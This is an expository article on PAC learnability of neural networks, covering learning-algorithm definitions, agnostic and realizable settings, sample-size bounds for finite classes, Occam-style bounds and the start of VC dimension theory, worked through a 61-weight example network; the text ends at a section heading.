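# PAC learnability of neural networks: what a learning algorithm and a consistent-hypothesis finder must do

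## The learning problem and what counts as a learning algorithm

Probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning, is a mathematical account of what it takes to learn a rule from examples. An algorithm receives a finite number of labelled cases and has to produce a rule that labels new cases from the same source well. The rule only has to be close to the best one available (the "approximately correct" part), and the algorithm may occasionally fail because the examples happen to be unrepresentative (the "probably" part). The computer scientist Leslie Valiant set out the first version in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), though the name came later. PAC learning is part of computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time learning requires.

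Neural networks are among the theory's main applications. The following sections use the framework and notation of *Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 1999), which sets aside the biological origins of these networks and treats each one as a nonlinear function with adjustable parameters. Learning means using data to choose those parameters.

### Examples, networks and errors

Anthony and Bartlett use a face recognition system at a secured entrance as one illustration of the learning problem. A labelled example is a pair $(x, y)$, where the input $x$ is a list of numbers describing an image and the label $y$ is 1 for a legitimate user and 0 for an imposter. A training sample consists of $m$ such pairs. The theory assumes that the pairs are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution $P$, and that the algorithm has no information about $P$ beyond the sample.

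$P$ is a distribution over pairs, so it determines both how often each input occurs and how likely each label is given that input. The same $x$ may therefore be labelled 1 on one occasion and 0 on another, for example because the image is blurred or the labeller made a mistake. The set-up does not require every input to have a correct label.

A feed-forward network consists of computation units connected without loops. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the products, subtracts a threshold and applies an activation function to the result. In the simplest networks the activation function is a step function, which outputs 1 if the result is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The network's architecture consists of its wiring and activation functions, which stay fixed. Each setting of the weights and thresholds gives one function from inputs to labels, and the hypothesis class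 $H$ is the set of all such functions.

The running example is a small network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) and one output unit. The hidden and output units use step activations, and every input feeds every hidden unit. Each hidden unit has 10 weights and a threshold, and the output unit has 5 weights and a threshold, so the network has 5 × 11 + 6 = 61 adjustable numbers. The class $H$ for this network contains every function that some choice of those 61 numbers produces. Many choices produce the same function. For example, doubling all the weights of a hidden unit together with its threshold doesn't change the function, and neither does swapping two hidden units along with their outgoing weights. The definitions below concern the functions, not the weights used to represent them.

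The error of a function $h$ under $P$ is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

$$\mathrm{er}_P(h) = P\{(x,y) : h(x) \neq y\}.$$

Since $P$ is unknown, the learner can't compute this error directly, but it can compute the sample error, which is the fraction of training examples that $h$ mislabels. If a setting of the 61 weights mislabels 30 of 1,000 training examples, its sample error is 0.03, but its error on $P$ could be higher or lower. The two can differ greatly when the sample is small. With only 20 examples, many settings of the weights may well fit all of them yet disagree with one another on nearly all other inputs.

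The third quantity is the standard against which the theory measures an algorithm's output. It is the smallest error that functions in $H$ can achieve:

$$\mathrm{opt}_P(H) = \inf_{g \in H} \mathrm{er}_P(g).$$

The formula uses an infimum rather than a minimum because an infinite class may contain functions whose errors approach a value that none of them reaches. Suppose that one setting of the 61 weights gives the true label of every input, and that noise then flips each label independently with probability 0.1. That setting has error 0.1. No function of $x$ can predict the flips, so none has a lower error, and $\mathrm{opt}_P(H) = 0.1$.

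### The definition, one quantifier at a time

Anthony and Bartlett define a learning algorithm for $H$ as a function $L$ that maps any training sample $z$ to a member of $H$ and has the following property.

> For every $\varepsilon$ in $(0,1)$ and every $\delta$ in $(0,1)$ there is a whole number $m_0(\varepsilon,\delta)$ such that, for every $m \geq m_0(\varepsilon,\delta)$ and every distribution $P$, if $z$ consists of $m$ independent draws from $P$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$
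>
> $$\mathrm{er}_P(L(z)) < \mathrm{opt}_P(H) + \varepsilon.$$

The class $H$ is learnable if it has a learning algorithm. In the careless clerk example with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the algorithm has to return weights whose error is below 0.15.

A learning algorithm must work for every accuracy parameter $\varepsilon > 0$, however small. A method that always gets within 0.05 of the optimum, but for some $P$ never gets closer no matter how much data it has, is not a learning algorithm in this sense, though it may be useful in practice.

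The definition includes the confidence parameter $\delta$ because samples are random. A thousand visitors to the entrance could, by an unlikely chance, all be imposters, and no algorithm can learn much about legitimate users from them. The probability $1-\delta$ refers to the draw of the sample. With $\delta = 0.01$, the algorithm finds a good function from at least 99% of samples in the long run. The definition gives no way to tell whether the function from a particular run is good.

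The definition quantifies $m_0$ before $P$, so $m_0$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the class, but one value has to work for all distributions. Anthony and Bartlett require this because $P$ is unknown, so someone deciding how much data to collect could not use a sample size that depended on it.

Reversing the order gives a much weaker requirement, in which each $P$ can have its own sufficient sample size. Certain nearest-neighbour rules, which simply label a new input using the labels of the closest training inputs, meet a requirement of this kind with a more ambitious target. For every $P$, their error approaches that of the best possible classifier of any kind as the data grow. But this convergence can be arbitrarily slow, depending on $P$, so these rules have no guarantee at any finite sample size that covers every distribution. Anthony and Bartlett give this as one of the main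 motivations for studying restricted classes such as neural networks. The target is then the best function in $H$, which may be a poor one, but we can prove rates that apply to every $P$.

The smallest $m_0(\varepsilon,\delta)$ that works for an algorithm is its sample complexity, and the smallest value over all learning algorithms for $H$ is the sample complexity of the class. Equivalently, an algorithm learns if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its error after training on $m$ examples exceeds $\mathrm{opt}_P(H)$ by less than some bound $\varepsilon_0(m,\delta)$ that does not depend on $P$ and shrinks to zero as $m$ grows.

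Using two parameters is partly a matter of convenience. One could instead require that the average error of the output, over all samples of size $m$, be at most $\mathrm{opt}_P(H) + \alpha$. If this holds with $\alpha = \varepsilon\delta$, Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$) gives the two-parameter version. Conversely, suppose the two-parameter version holds with $\varepsilon = \delta = \alpha/2$. Then the excess error is below $\alpha/2$ except on a set of samples of probability at most $\alpha/2$, where it is at most 1, so the average excess is at most $\alpha$. The same classes are therefore learnable under either definition, although the sample sizes change.

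A learning algorithm in this definition is only a function from samples to members of $H$, so it may be one that no computer can evaluate in a reasonable time. An obvious candidate is empirical risk minimization, which returns a function with the least sample error. The definition does not limit how long the search for that function takes.

### Where the labels come from

The definition above makes no assumption about the source of the labels, so this setting is called agnostic. The realizable setting adds the assumption that some function $t$ in $H$ labels every example correctly. In the running example, some setting of the 61 weights would then reproduce every label that will ever occur. Under this assumption $\mathrm{opt}_P(H) = 0$, so the algorithm has to bring its error below $\varepsilon$. Anthony and Bartlett call this the "restricted model". The algorithm now has to succeed only for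 those distributions $P$ that some member of $H$ fits perfectly.

Any algorithm that succeeds in the agnostic setting therefore succeeds in the realizable one, but the converse can fail. For example, a procedure might return a function in $H$ that fits the whole sample if one exists, and an arbitrary member of $H$ otherwise. In the realizable setting a perfect fit always exists, so the procedure learns classes that are not too rich. It fails in the careless clerk example because, when a tenth of the labels are wrong, a large sample will almost certainly have no perfect fit in $H$, and the procedure can return any member of $H$.

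The realizable setting came first. Valiant worked with Boolean expressions (formulas built from true-or-false variables) instead of networks. The data also differed slightly, in that the algorithm received random positive examples and could ask an oracle whether a given case was positive. The algorithm had to work for every target expression in the class and every distribution over the positive examples, and its output had to belong to the same class. A single parameter, $h$, set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to $1/h$. With probability at least $1 - 1/h$, the output had to reject all negative cases and miss positive ones of total probability at most $1/h$, so $h = 100$ meant 99% confidence and at most 1% missed. Valiant noted that two separate parameters would be more precise. The 1984 definition also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, a condition that Anthony and Bartlett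 treat separately from the definition.

The agnostic version goes back to David Haussler, who rebuilt the PAC model on statistical decision theory in 1992. *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994) builds on his work and introduces the word "agnostic", from a root meaning "not known", because the designer of an algorithm should not assume that the data have a simple explanation. Haussler had dealt with the statistical side. Kearns and colleagues asked what an agnostic learner could do in a reasonable amount of time, and many of their results were negative. Their agnostic PAC model is a little narrower than the definition above, because each input still has one correct label, given by a function that may be arbitrarily complicated. Anthony and Bartlett also allow conflicting labels for the same input.

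The definition is still in use. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) states the goal in the same terms, as learning a classifier competitive with the best member of $H$ under an unknown distribution. It traces the subject to Valiant and to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work in the 1960s and 1970s.

### What the algorithm may return

Anthony and Bartlett's definition requires the output to belong to $H$. This is called proper learning, and it means that a learner for the 61-weight network must return 61 numbers. In improper learning, the output is still compared with $\mathrm{opt}_P(H)$, but it may be any predictor that a computer can evaluate quickly, such as a larger network or something that is not a network. Kearns and colleagues build this distinction into their definition with a hypothesis class, which contains the permitted outputs, and a "touchstone"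 class, which sets the standard that the output must approach.

Giving the algorithm more freedom in its output can make its task easier. Kearns and colleagues give an example from Boolean logic. Suppose the target is an OR of a few ANDs, such as "($a$ and $b$) or ($c$ and $d$)". Multiplying out the brackets turns it into an AND of ORs, "($a$ or $c$) and ($a$ or $d$) and ($b$ or $c$) and ($b$ or $d$)". Every formula of the first kind with $k$ terms has an equivalent of the second kind with at most $k$ variables in each bracket. In the realizable setting, a fast learning algorithm exists for targets of the first kind if it may write its answer in the second form. The second class is larger, but its formulas have a form that is easier to work with. What a proof that learning is hard implies for networks therefore depends greatly on whether it covers only proper learners or improper ones too.

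### Three questions, and the vocabulary of hardness

Anthony and Bartlett divide the study of a learning system into approximation, estimation and computation.

Approximation is the question of whether $H$ contains a good function, that is, how large $\mathrm{opt}_P(H)$ is. If the ten inputs of the running example are all 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible inputs and $2^{1024}$ ways to label them. A counting bound in Anthony and Bartlett's book shows that the 61-weight network can compute fewer than $2^{494}$ of these labellings, which is a tiny fraction. Larger networks do better. With smooth activation functions and enough hidden units, a two-layer network with a real-valued output can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired.

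Estimation is the question of how many examples are enough, and the answer depends on how rich $H$ is. For infinite classes, the VC dimension measures this richness with a single whole number. There is a trade-off between estimation and approximation, because enlarging the network can lower $\mathrm{opt}_P(H)$ but tends to raise the number of examples needed to get near it.

To study how long it takes to turn a sample into a good function, we consider a family of networks, one for each number of inputs $n$, and analyze how the number of steps grows with $n$.

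An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed polynomial in the size of its input, such as $n^3$, bounds the number of steps. For $n = 100$ that is a million steps, whereas $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can this network fit these 500 labelled examples?" is in NP because, given suitable weights, a computer can check the fit by running the network 500 times. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Learning algorithms work from random samples, so hardness results about them must also cover randomized algorithms. A problem is in the class RP if a polynomial-time randomized algorithm always answers "no" when the truth is "no", and answers "yes" with probability at least one half when the truth is "yes". Twenty independent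 runs would all miss a true "yes" with probability less than one in a million. If an NP-hard problem were in RP, all of NP would be. Most complexity theorists believe that RP and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so hardness results for learning commonly take the form "unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm exists".

Some other hardness results rest on a stronger assumption that is now known to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each, needs a number of steps exponential in $n$. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Podcast about the Topic* that the algorithm's running time grows roughly like $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for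 3-SAT* (2026) followed within days, with a method that also counts the satisfying assignments and a proof formalized in the proof checker Lean. Such running times still grow faster than every polynomial, so the refutation does not show that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) also pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. It also does not affect the assumption that RP and NP differ. However, a theorem that assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

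### What falls outside the guarantee

An algorithm can satisfy the definition and still return a useless function, because the guarantee is relative to $\mathrm{opt}_P(H)$, which can be large. Suppose a fair coin flip determines every label. Then every function has error one half, so $\mathrm{opt}_P(H)$ is one half, and an algorithm that returns a random setting of the 61 weights meets the requirement for this $P$. Proving that a class is learnable does not show that it was a sensible class to choose.

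The guarantee also averages over inputs, so it does not limit the error within any set of inputs whose total probability is below $\varepsilon$. Suppose that one visitor in a thousand at the secured entrance is an imposter. A function that admits everybody has error 0.001, so it passes with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, even though the purpose of the system was to catch imposters. Setting $\varepsilon$ below 0.001 rules this function out once $\mathrm{opt}_P(H)$ is small enough, but requires a larger sample. Alternatively, one can collect extra images of imposters, but the guarantee then applies to the distribution of the new sample and not to the people who arrive at the door.

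## Networks with finitely many weight settings

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a network has only finitely many weight settings and its class $H$ is finite. If every input is a list of $n$ zeros and ones, $H$ is finite whatever the precision of the weights, because the $2^n$ possible inputs have only finitely many labellings. When $H$ is finite, counting its functions is enough to find a sufficient sample size.

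### When some function in H fits every example

Take a single function $h$, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and suppose its error is at least $\varepsilon$. Each training example has probability at least $\varepsilon$ of exposing a mistake. The examples are independent, so the probability that $h$ labels all $m$ of them correctly is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \leq e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

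With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $m = 93$ this is below 0.01. So 93 examples are enough to test one function at 99% confidence.

A learning algorithm, however, reads the sample first and then picks a function that fits it. If $H$ contains 100,000 bad functions and each has a 1% chance of fitting all 93 examples, then on average about a thousand of them will fit, and the algorithm may return one of them. The sample has to be large enough that probably no bad function fits it.

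The union bound handles this. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are related. There are at most $|H|$ bad functions, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

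With this many examples, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that every consistent hypothesis has error below $\varepsilon$. In the realizable setting a consistent hypothesis always exists, so any algorithm that returns one is a learning algorithm for $H$.

The proof does not depend on how the algorithm finds a consistent hypothesis, so the same guarantee holds for exhaustive search, gradient descent, a lucky guess, and even an algorithm that always returns the consistent hypothesis in $H$ with the largest true error. The bound does not limit the time needed to find a consistent hypothesis, which can be very long.

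The sample bound grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class $H$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, doubling the number of functions adds about 14 examples. The bound is also logarithmic in $1/\delta$, so lowering $\delta$ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 184 examples, however large $H$ is.

### When no function fits every example

In the agnostic setting there may be no consistent hypothesis, so the algorithm returns a function with the least sample error instead. To show that this works, we need sample errors to be close to true errors.

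For one function chosen in advance, the sample error is the average of $m$ independent results, each 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expected value:

$$\Pr\big(|\text{sample error of } h - \mathrm{er}_P(h)| \geq a\big) \leq 2e^{-2a^2m}.$$

By the union bound, the probability that this happens for any function in $H$ is at most $2|H|e^{-2a^2m}$. Now set $a = \varepsilon/2$. The probability is at most $\delta$ when

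$$m \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

With a sample of this size, the sample errors of all functions in $H$ are probably within $\varepsilon/2$ of their true errors at once, a property known as uniform convergence. Let $h^*$ be the best function in $H$ (a finite class always has one) and let $\hat h$ be the function the algorithm returns. The true error of $\hat h$ is less than its sample error plus $\varepsilon/2$. Its sample error is no larger than that of $h^*$, because the algorithm minimizes sample error. The sample error of $h^*$ is less than $\mathrm{opt}_P(H) + \varepsilon/2$. Therefore $\mathrm{er}_P(\hat h) < \mathrm{opt}_P(H) + \varepsilon$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) state the bound in this form in *Understanding Machine Learning*.

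Uniform convergence also bounds the true error of functions that do not minimize the sample error. If a training method stops at a function that mislabels 3% of the sample, its true error is probably below $0.03 + \varepsilon/2$. This bound does not compare the function with the best one in $H$.

In the agnostic setting, the required sample size grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ rather than $1/\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples the sample instead of doubling it. In the realizable setting, a single mistake rules a function out, and a function with error $\varepsilon$ makes its first mistake after about $1/\varepsilon$ examples on average. In the agnostic setting, even the best function makes mistakes, so the algorithm has to compare error rates. Suppose the best function has error 0.10 and a rival has error 0.15. On $m$ examples, the sample error of a function with true error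 $p$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, which is about $0.3/\sqrt{m}$ for the best function. To make this small compared with a gap of $\varepsilon$ between the two errors, $m$ has to grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The standard deviation shrinks as $p$ approaches zero, so there is a middle ground between the two rates. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, attributes the difference between the realizable and agnostic cases to this falling variance, and gives a bound that takes advantage of it. If a function chosen in advance has sample error $\hat e$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true error is at most

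$$\hat e + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat e\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

When $\hat e = 0$, the square-root term vanishes and only the $1/m$ term remains. Replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(|H|/\delta)$ makes the bound hold for the whole class $H$ at once. A network that mislabels 1% of a large sample therefore gets a better guarantee than the Hoeffding bound gives, even if no network in its class fits the sample perfectly.

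### Counting networks

Suppose a network has $W$ adjustable numbers and a computer stores each in $b$ bits. There are $2^b$ choices for each number and $2^{bW}$ settings in all. Every function in $H$ comes from at least one setting, so

$$|H| \leq 2^{bW} \quad\text{and}\quad \ln|H| \leq bW\ln 2 \approx 0.69\,bW.$$

The sufficient sample size therefore grows in proportion to the number of bits needed to write the network down.

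The running example has 61 weights and thresholds at 8 bits each, so $bW = 488$ and $\ln|H|$ is at most about 338. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound in the realizable setting is $(338.3 + 4.6)/0.05$, or about 6,860 examples. In the agnostic setting it is $800 \times (338.3 + 5.3)$, or about 275,000 examples, which is larger by a factor close to $2/\varepsilon = 40$.

Langford's formula gives a rate between these rates. If we only want to know that the returned network's true error exceeds its sample error by at most 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 68,600 examples, whatever the sample error. Langford's formula requires about 21,400 when the sample error is 1%.

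Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this way of counting the "discretization trick". With 64-bit numbers, a class with $d$ parameters has at most $2^{64d}$ members. They note the drawback that the resulting bound depends on how a particular machine represents numbers. Moving the running example from 8-bit to 64-bit weights multiplies $\ln|H|$ by eight and raises the realizable bound to about 54,200 examples, although the extra precision may barely change what the network can do.

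When the inputs are binary, we can count functions instead of weight settings. A perceptron is a single unit with a step activation, and here it has $n$ binary inputs and real-valued weights. For each input, a plane in the space of all weight settings separates the settings that produce a 1 from those that produce a 0. The $2^n$ inputs give $2^n$ planes, which cut the space into regions. Settings in the same region compute the same function, so there are at most as many functions as regions.

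With two inputs there are four planes and 14 regions, and the perceptron computes 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two it can't compute are "exactly one input is 1" and its opposite. For $n \geq 2$, a perceptron with $n$ inputs computes at most $2^{n^2}$ functions, a small fraction of the $2^{2^n}$ possible labellings when $n \geq 5$. According to *Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements, and random tensors* (2018), Zuev showed in 1989 that this upper bound is asymptotically tight. The exact number is unknown in general, but *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) proves an estimate that holds for every $n$.

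*The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (2019) defines the capacity of an architecture as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions it can compute, which is the number of bits needed to specify one of them. A perceptron with $n$ binary inputs has a capacity of at most $n^2$ bits, even though each weight could have infinitely many digits.

The same idea works for the whole network in the running example. Each of the five hidden units can compute at most $2^{100}$ functions of the ten binary inputs, and the output unit can compute at most $2^{25}$ functions of its five binary inputs, so the network can compute at most $2^{525}$ functions. Anthony and Bartlett's bound of $2^{494}$, mentioned earlier, is somewhat tighter.

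The table gives sufficient sample sizes for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$. In the binary-weight perceptron, an example from Anthony and Bartlett's book, each weight is 0 or 1 and the threshold is a whole number from 0 to $n$, so $|H| \leq (n+1)2^n$.

| Class (10 inputs) | Bound on the number of functions | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary-weight perceptron | $11 \times 2^{10}$ | 280 | 11,700 |
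| Perceptron, 8-bit weights | $2^{88}$ | 1,310 | 53,000 |
| Perceptron, real weights, binary inputs | $2^{100}$ | 1,480 | 59,700 |
| 61-weight network, 8-bit weights | $2^{488}$ | 6,860 | 275,000 |
| 61-weight network, real weights, binary inputs | $2^{494}$ | 6,940 | 278,000 |
| 61-weight network, 64-bit weights | $2^{3904}$ | 54,200 | 2,170,000 |

In the realizable setting with binary inputs, weights of unlimited precision require only about 80 more examples than 8-bit weights. The 54,200 examples for 64-bit weights are therefore far more than binary inputs require. For real-valued inputs, counting does not reduce the figure in this way.

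### Giving some functions more weight than others

The union bound above gives each function an equal share, $\delta/|H|$, of the permitted failure probability, but the proof does not require the shares to be equal. We can instead assign each function $h$ a number $p(h) > 0$ before seeing the data, with the numbers summing to at most 1, and give $h$ the share $\delta p(h)$.

In the realizable setting, a function whose error is at least

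$$\varepsilon_h = \frac{1}{m}\left(\ln\frac{1}{p(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

fits all $m$ examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon_h m} = \delta p(h)$. Adding up over all functions gives at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every consistent $h$ has error below its own $\varepsilon_h$. To bring the bound for a particular $h$ down to $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have

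$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{p(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

This is the earlier bound with $\ln(1/p(h))$ in place of $\ln|H|$, and setting $p(h) = 1/|H|$ for every function recovers it exactly. The same change works with Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error of every $h$ is at most its sample error plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

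Langford calls this the Occam's razor bound, and puts quotation marks around "prior" as a name for $p$ because $p$ need not reflect anyone's beliefs about which functions are likely to be correct. A poor choice of $p$ weakens the bound but leaves it valid.

Langford's example is a rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If we chose the rule before seeing any of these days, the 90% confidence interval for its true error runs from 0.26 to 0.50. If we instead chose it from several candidates after seeing the data, and it had a weight of 0.1, the interval is modestly wider, from 0.22 to 0.54.

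The learner must fix $p$ before seeing the data. If it first found a consistent network $h$ and then set $p(h) = 1$, the term $\ln(1/p(h))$ would be 0, and the formula would wrongly give 93 examples as enough.

The weighted bound also applies to countably infinite classes, for which $\ln|H|$ is infinite. The guarantee then differs from the one in the definition of a learning algorithm, because $p(h)$ must become arbitrarily small in an infinite class, so no single sample size covers every function. We know how good the bound is only after we see which function the algorithm returned.

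### Short hypotheses

One way to choose $p$ is to describe each function by a string of bits, using a code in which no description is the beginning of another. If $|h|$ is the length of the description of $h$, set $p(h) = 2^{-|h|}$. To see that these numbers add up to at most 1, toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for tails and 1 for heads, and stop as soon as the string is a valid description. The probability of stopping at $h$ is exactly $2^{-|h|}$, and the probabilities of different outcomes can't add up to more than 1. The sufficient sample size becomes

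$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(|h|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For the running network, one such code starts with 61 bits that mark which weights and thresholds are nonzero, then lists the nonzero ones at 8 bits each. A network with 15 nonzero numbers takes $61 + 120 = 181$ bits. If it fits the sample, about 2,600 examples are enough for an error below 0.05 at 99% confidence, compared with 6,860 under equal weights. A network with no zeros takes 549 bits and needs about 7,700 examples, more than under equal weights.

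Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a polynomial-time method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with any set of observations yields a learning algorithm in Valiant's sense. Occam's razor is the maxim, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, that one should prefer simpler explanations.

The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* allows the hypothesis to be much longer than the shortest consistent one, and its length can grow with the sample size $m$, provided that it grows more slowly than $m$. Let $s$ be the length of the shortest description of the true labelling rule. An Occam algorithm returns a consistent hypothesis of at most $(ns)^\alpha m^\beta$ bits, where $\alpha \geq 0$ and $0 \leq \beta < 1$ are constants. There are only about $2^{(ns)^\alpha m^\beta}$ such hypotheses, so $\ln|H|$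 in the realizable bound is roughly $(ns)^\alpha m^\beta$. The bound requires $\varepsilon m$ to exceed this number plus $\ln(1/\delta)$, and a large enough $m$ satisfies this because $\beta < 1$.

The sufficient sample size depends heavily on $\beta$. It grows like $((ns)^\alpha/\varepsilon)^{1/(1-\beta)}$, so the exponent is 2 when $\beta = 0.5$ and 10 when $\beta = 0.9$. The argument fails at $\beta = 1$, as it should, because a program can always fit the sample by storing it in a table and answering "no" for all other inputs. With $n$ binary inputs the table takes $n+1$ bits per example, and we would not expect it to predict anything. This is why Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, describe the result as a link between learning and data compression, in which the hypothesis has to explain the sample and also be sufficiently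 more compact than it.

*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes the common reading of these theorems as a proof that simple explanations are more likely to be true. The proof above also gives a reason to be careful with that reading, because it uses only the numbers $p(h)$. A list of 1,000 extremely long programs, fixed in advance with weight 1/1,000 each, therefore gets a better guarantee than a 20-bit program gets from a code. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David similarly note that one language may describe a function in 3 bits while another needs 100,000. Either language gives a valid bound if we choose it before seeing the data. The guarantee comes from committing in advance to a limited set of possibilities, and short descriptions are a convenient way to do that.

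### What the count leaves out

The bound $|H| \leq 2^{bW}$ counts weight settings separately even when they compute the same function, as they do when they differ only in the order of the hidden units. The network in the running example has five hidden units, which can be ordered in 120 ways. Dividing the bound by 120 lowers its natural logarithm by less than 5, which removes only about 96 of the 6,860 examples.

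The uneven repetition of functions across weight settings matters much more. If the 61 numbers of the running network are drawn uniformly at random from the whole numbers between −128 and 127, then with probability at least $1/64$ all five outgoing weights are zero or positive and the output threshold is zero or negative. The network then outputs 1 for every input, so this single function accounts for at least $1/64$ of all $2^{488}$ settings. Functions that depend on the exact values of most weights come up far more rarely.

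Two papers have examined this imbalance in larger networks through experiments and theory. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that a disproportionate share of weight settings map to simple functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports a bias towards functions that give most inputs the same label. It also notes that the earlier argument predicts that any bias will favour simple functions but does not explain why networks are biased at all.

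Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turn the imbalance into a bound on the number of examples. They analyze a procedure that draws weight settings at random until one fits the whole sample. Let $\tilde p$ be the probability that one random draw computes the true labelling rule. The procedure then needs at most about $1/\tilde p$ draws on average, so in effect it chooses from a list of about $1/\tilde p$ functions that it could have written down before seeing the data. The realizable bound applies with $\ln(1/\tilde p)$ in place of $\ln|H|$. Allowing for the random length of the list, they prove that

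$$m > \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\tilde p} + 3\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

is enough (for $\delta < 1/5$ and $\tilde p < 1/2$).

For example, suppose that a version of the running network with only one hidden unit could compute the true rule. A random draw computes it if one particular hidden unit has the right 10 weights and threshold, its outgoing weight and the output threshold are right, and the other four outgoing weights are zero. This fixes 17 of the 61 numbers. The other 44 can take any value because they belong to hidden units that don't affect the output. Hence $\tilde p$ is at least $2^{-8 \times 17} = 2^{-136}$, and about 2,200 examples are enough at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Each additional hidden unit would fix only one more number, its outgoing weight, but would add 12 numbers to the plain count.

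The reduction in examples depends on the true rule and on choosing at random among the consistent settings. If the rule needs all five hidden units, the same calculation fixes all 61 numbers and gives about 7,080 examples, slightly more than the plain count. An algorithm that searches another way could return rare functions more often, so its guarantee requires the original 6,860 examples.

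## Networks with real-valued weights and the VC dimension

Counting stops working once both the weights and the inputs are real numbers. Consider a unit with a single input $x$ that outputs 1 when $x \geq \theta$ and 0 otherwise. Every threshold $\theta$ gives a different function, so $|H|$ is infinite, and so is any sample bound that contains $\ln|H|$. Yet this class is very limited. On 100 distinct inputs it produces only 101 labellings, because the labels depend only on how many of the inputs lie below $\theta$. (Allowing a negative weight as well would give 200.)

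### Counting labellings instead of functions

The growth function $\Pi_H(m)$ is the largest number of labellings that the functions in $H$ can produce on $m$ inputs. It is at most $2^m$, and also at most $|H|$ if $H$ is finite.

For a perceptron with $n$ real inputs, we can find the growth function by counting regions in the space of weight settings, as we did for binary inputs, with one plane for each of the $m$ inputs. When we add one more plane, it splits some of the existing regions in two. The number it splits equals the number of regions that the old planes mark out on the new plane, which has one dimension fewer. Solving this recursion gives

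$$\Pi_H(m) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{m-1}{k}.$$

With two inputs and four points this is $2(1+3+3) = 14$, the number we found earlier for the four binary inputs. With ten inputs and 1,000 points it is about $5 \times 10^{23}$, out of about $10^{301}$ possible labellings.

$H$ shatters a set of $m$ inputs if it produces all $2^m$ labellings of that set. The VC dimension of $H$, written $d$, is the size of the largest set that $H$ shatters, and it is infinite if $H$ shatters arbitrarily large sets. VC stands for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced the idea in 1971.

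The formula above gives the VC dimension of the perceptron. When $m \leq n+1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^{m-1}$, so $\Pi_H(m) = 2^m$. When $m = n+2$, the sum omits the last coefficient, so $\Pi_H(m) < 2^m$. The VC dimension is therefore $n+1$, which is also the total number of weights and thresholds. In the plane, a perceptron shatters the three corners of a triangle. It does not shatter three points on a line, because it can't give the middle point a label that differs from both of the others. The VC dimension in the plane is still 3, because only one set of three points needs to be shattered.

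The VC dimension controls the whole growth function. Sauer's lemma, which several mathematicians proved independently around 1970, states that if $d$ is finite then for $m \geq d$

$$\Pi_H(m) \leq \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i} \leq \left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^d.$$

For any class, the number of labellings either doubles with every extra input, or doubles only up to $m = d$ and then grows no faster than a polynomial of degree $d$.

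### Comparing the sample with a second sample

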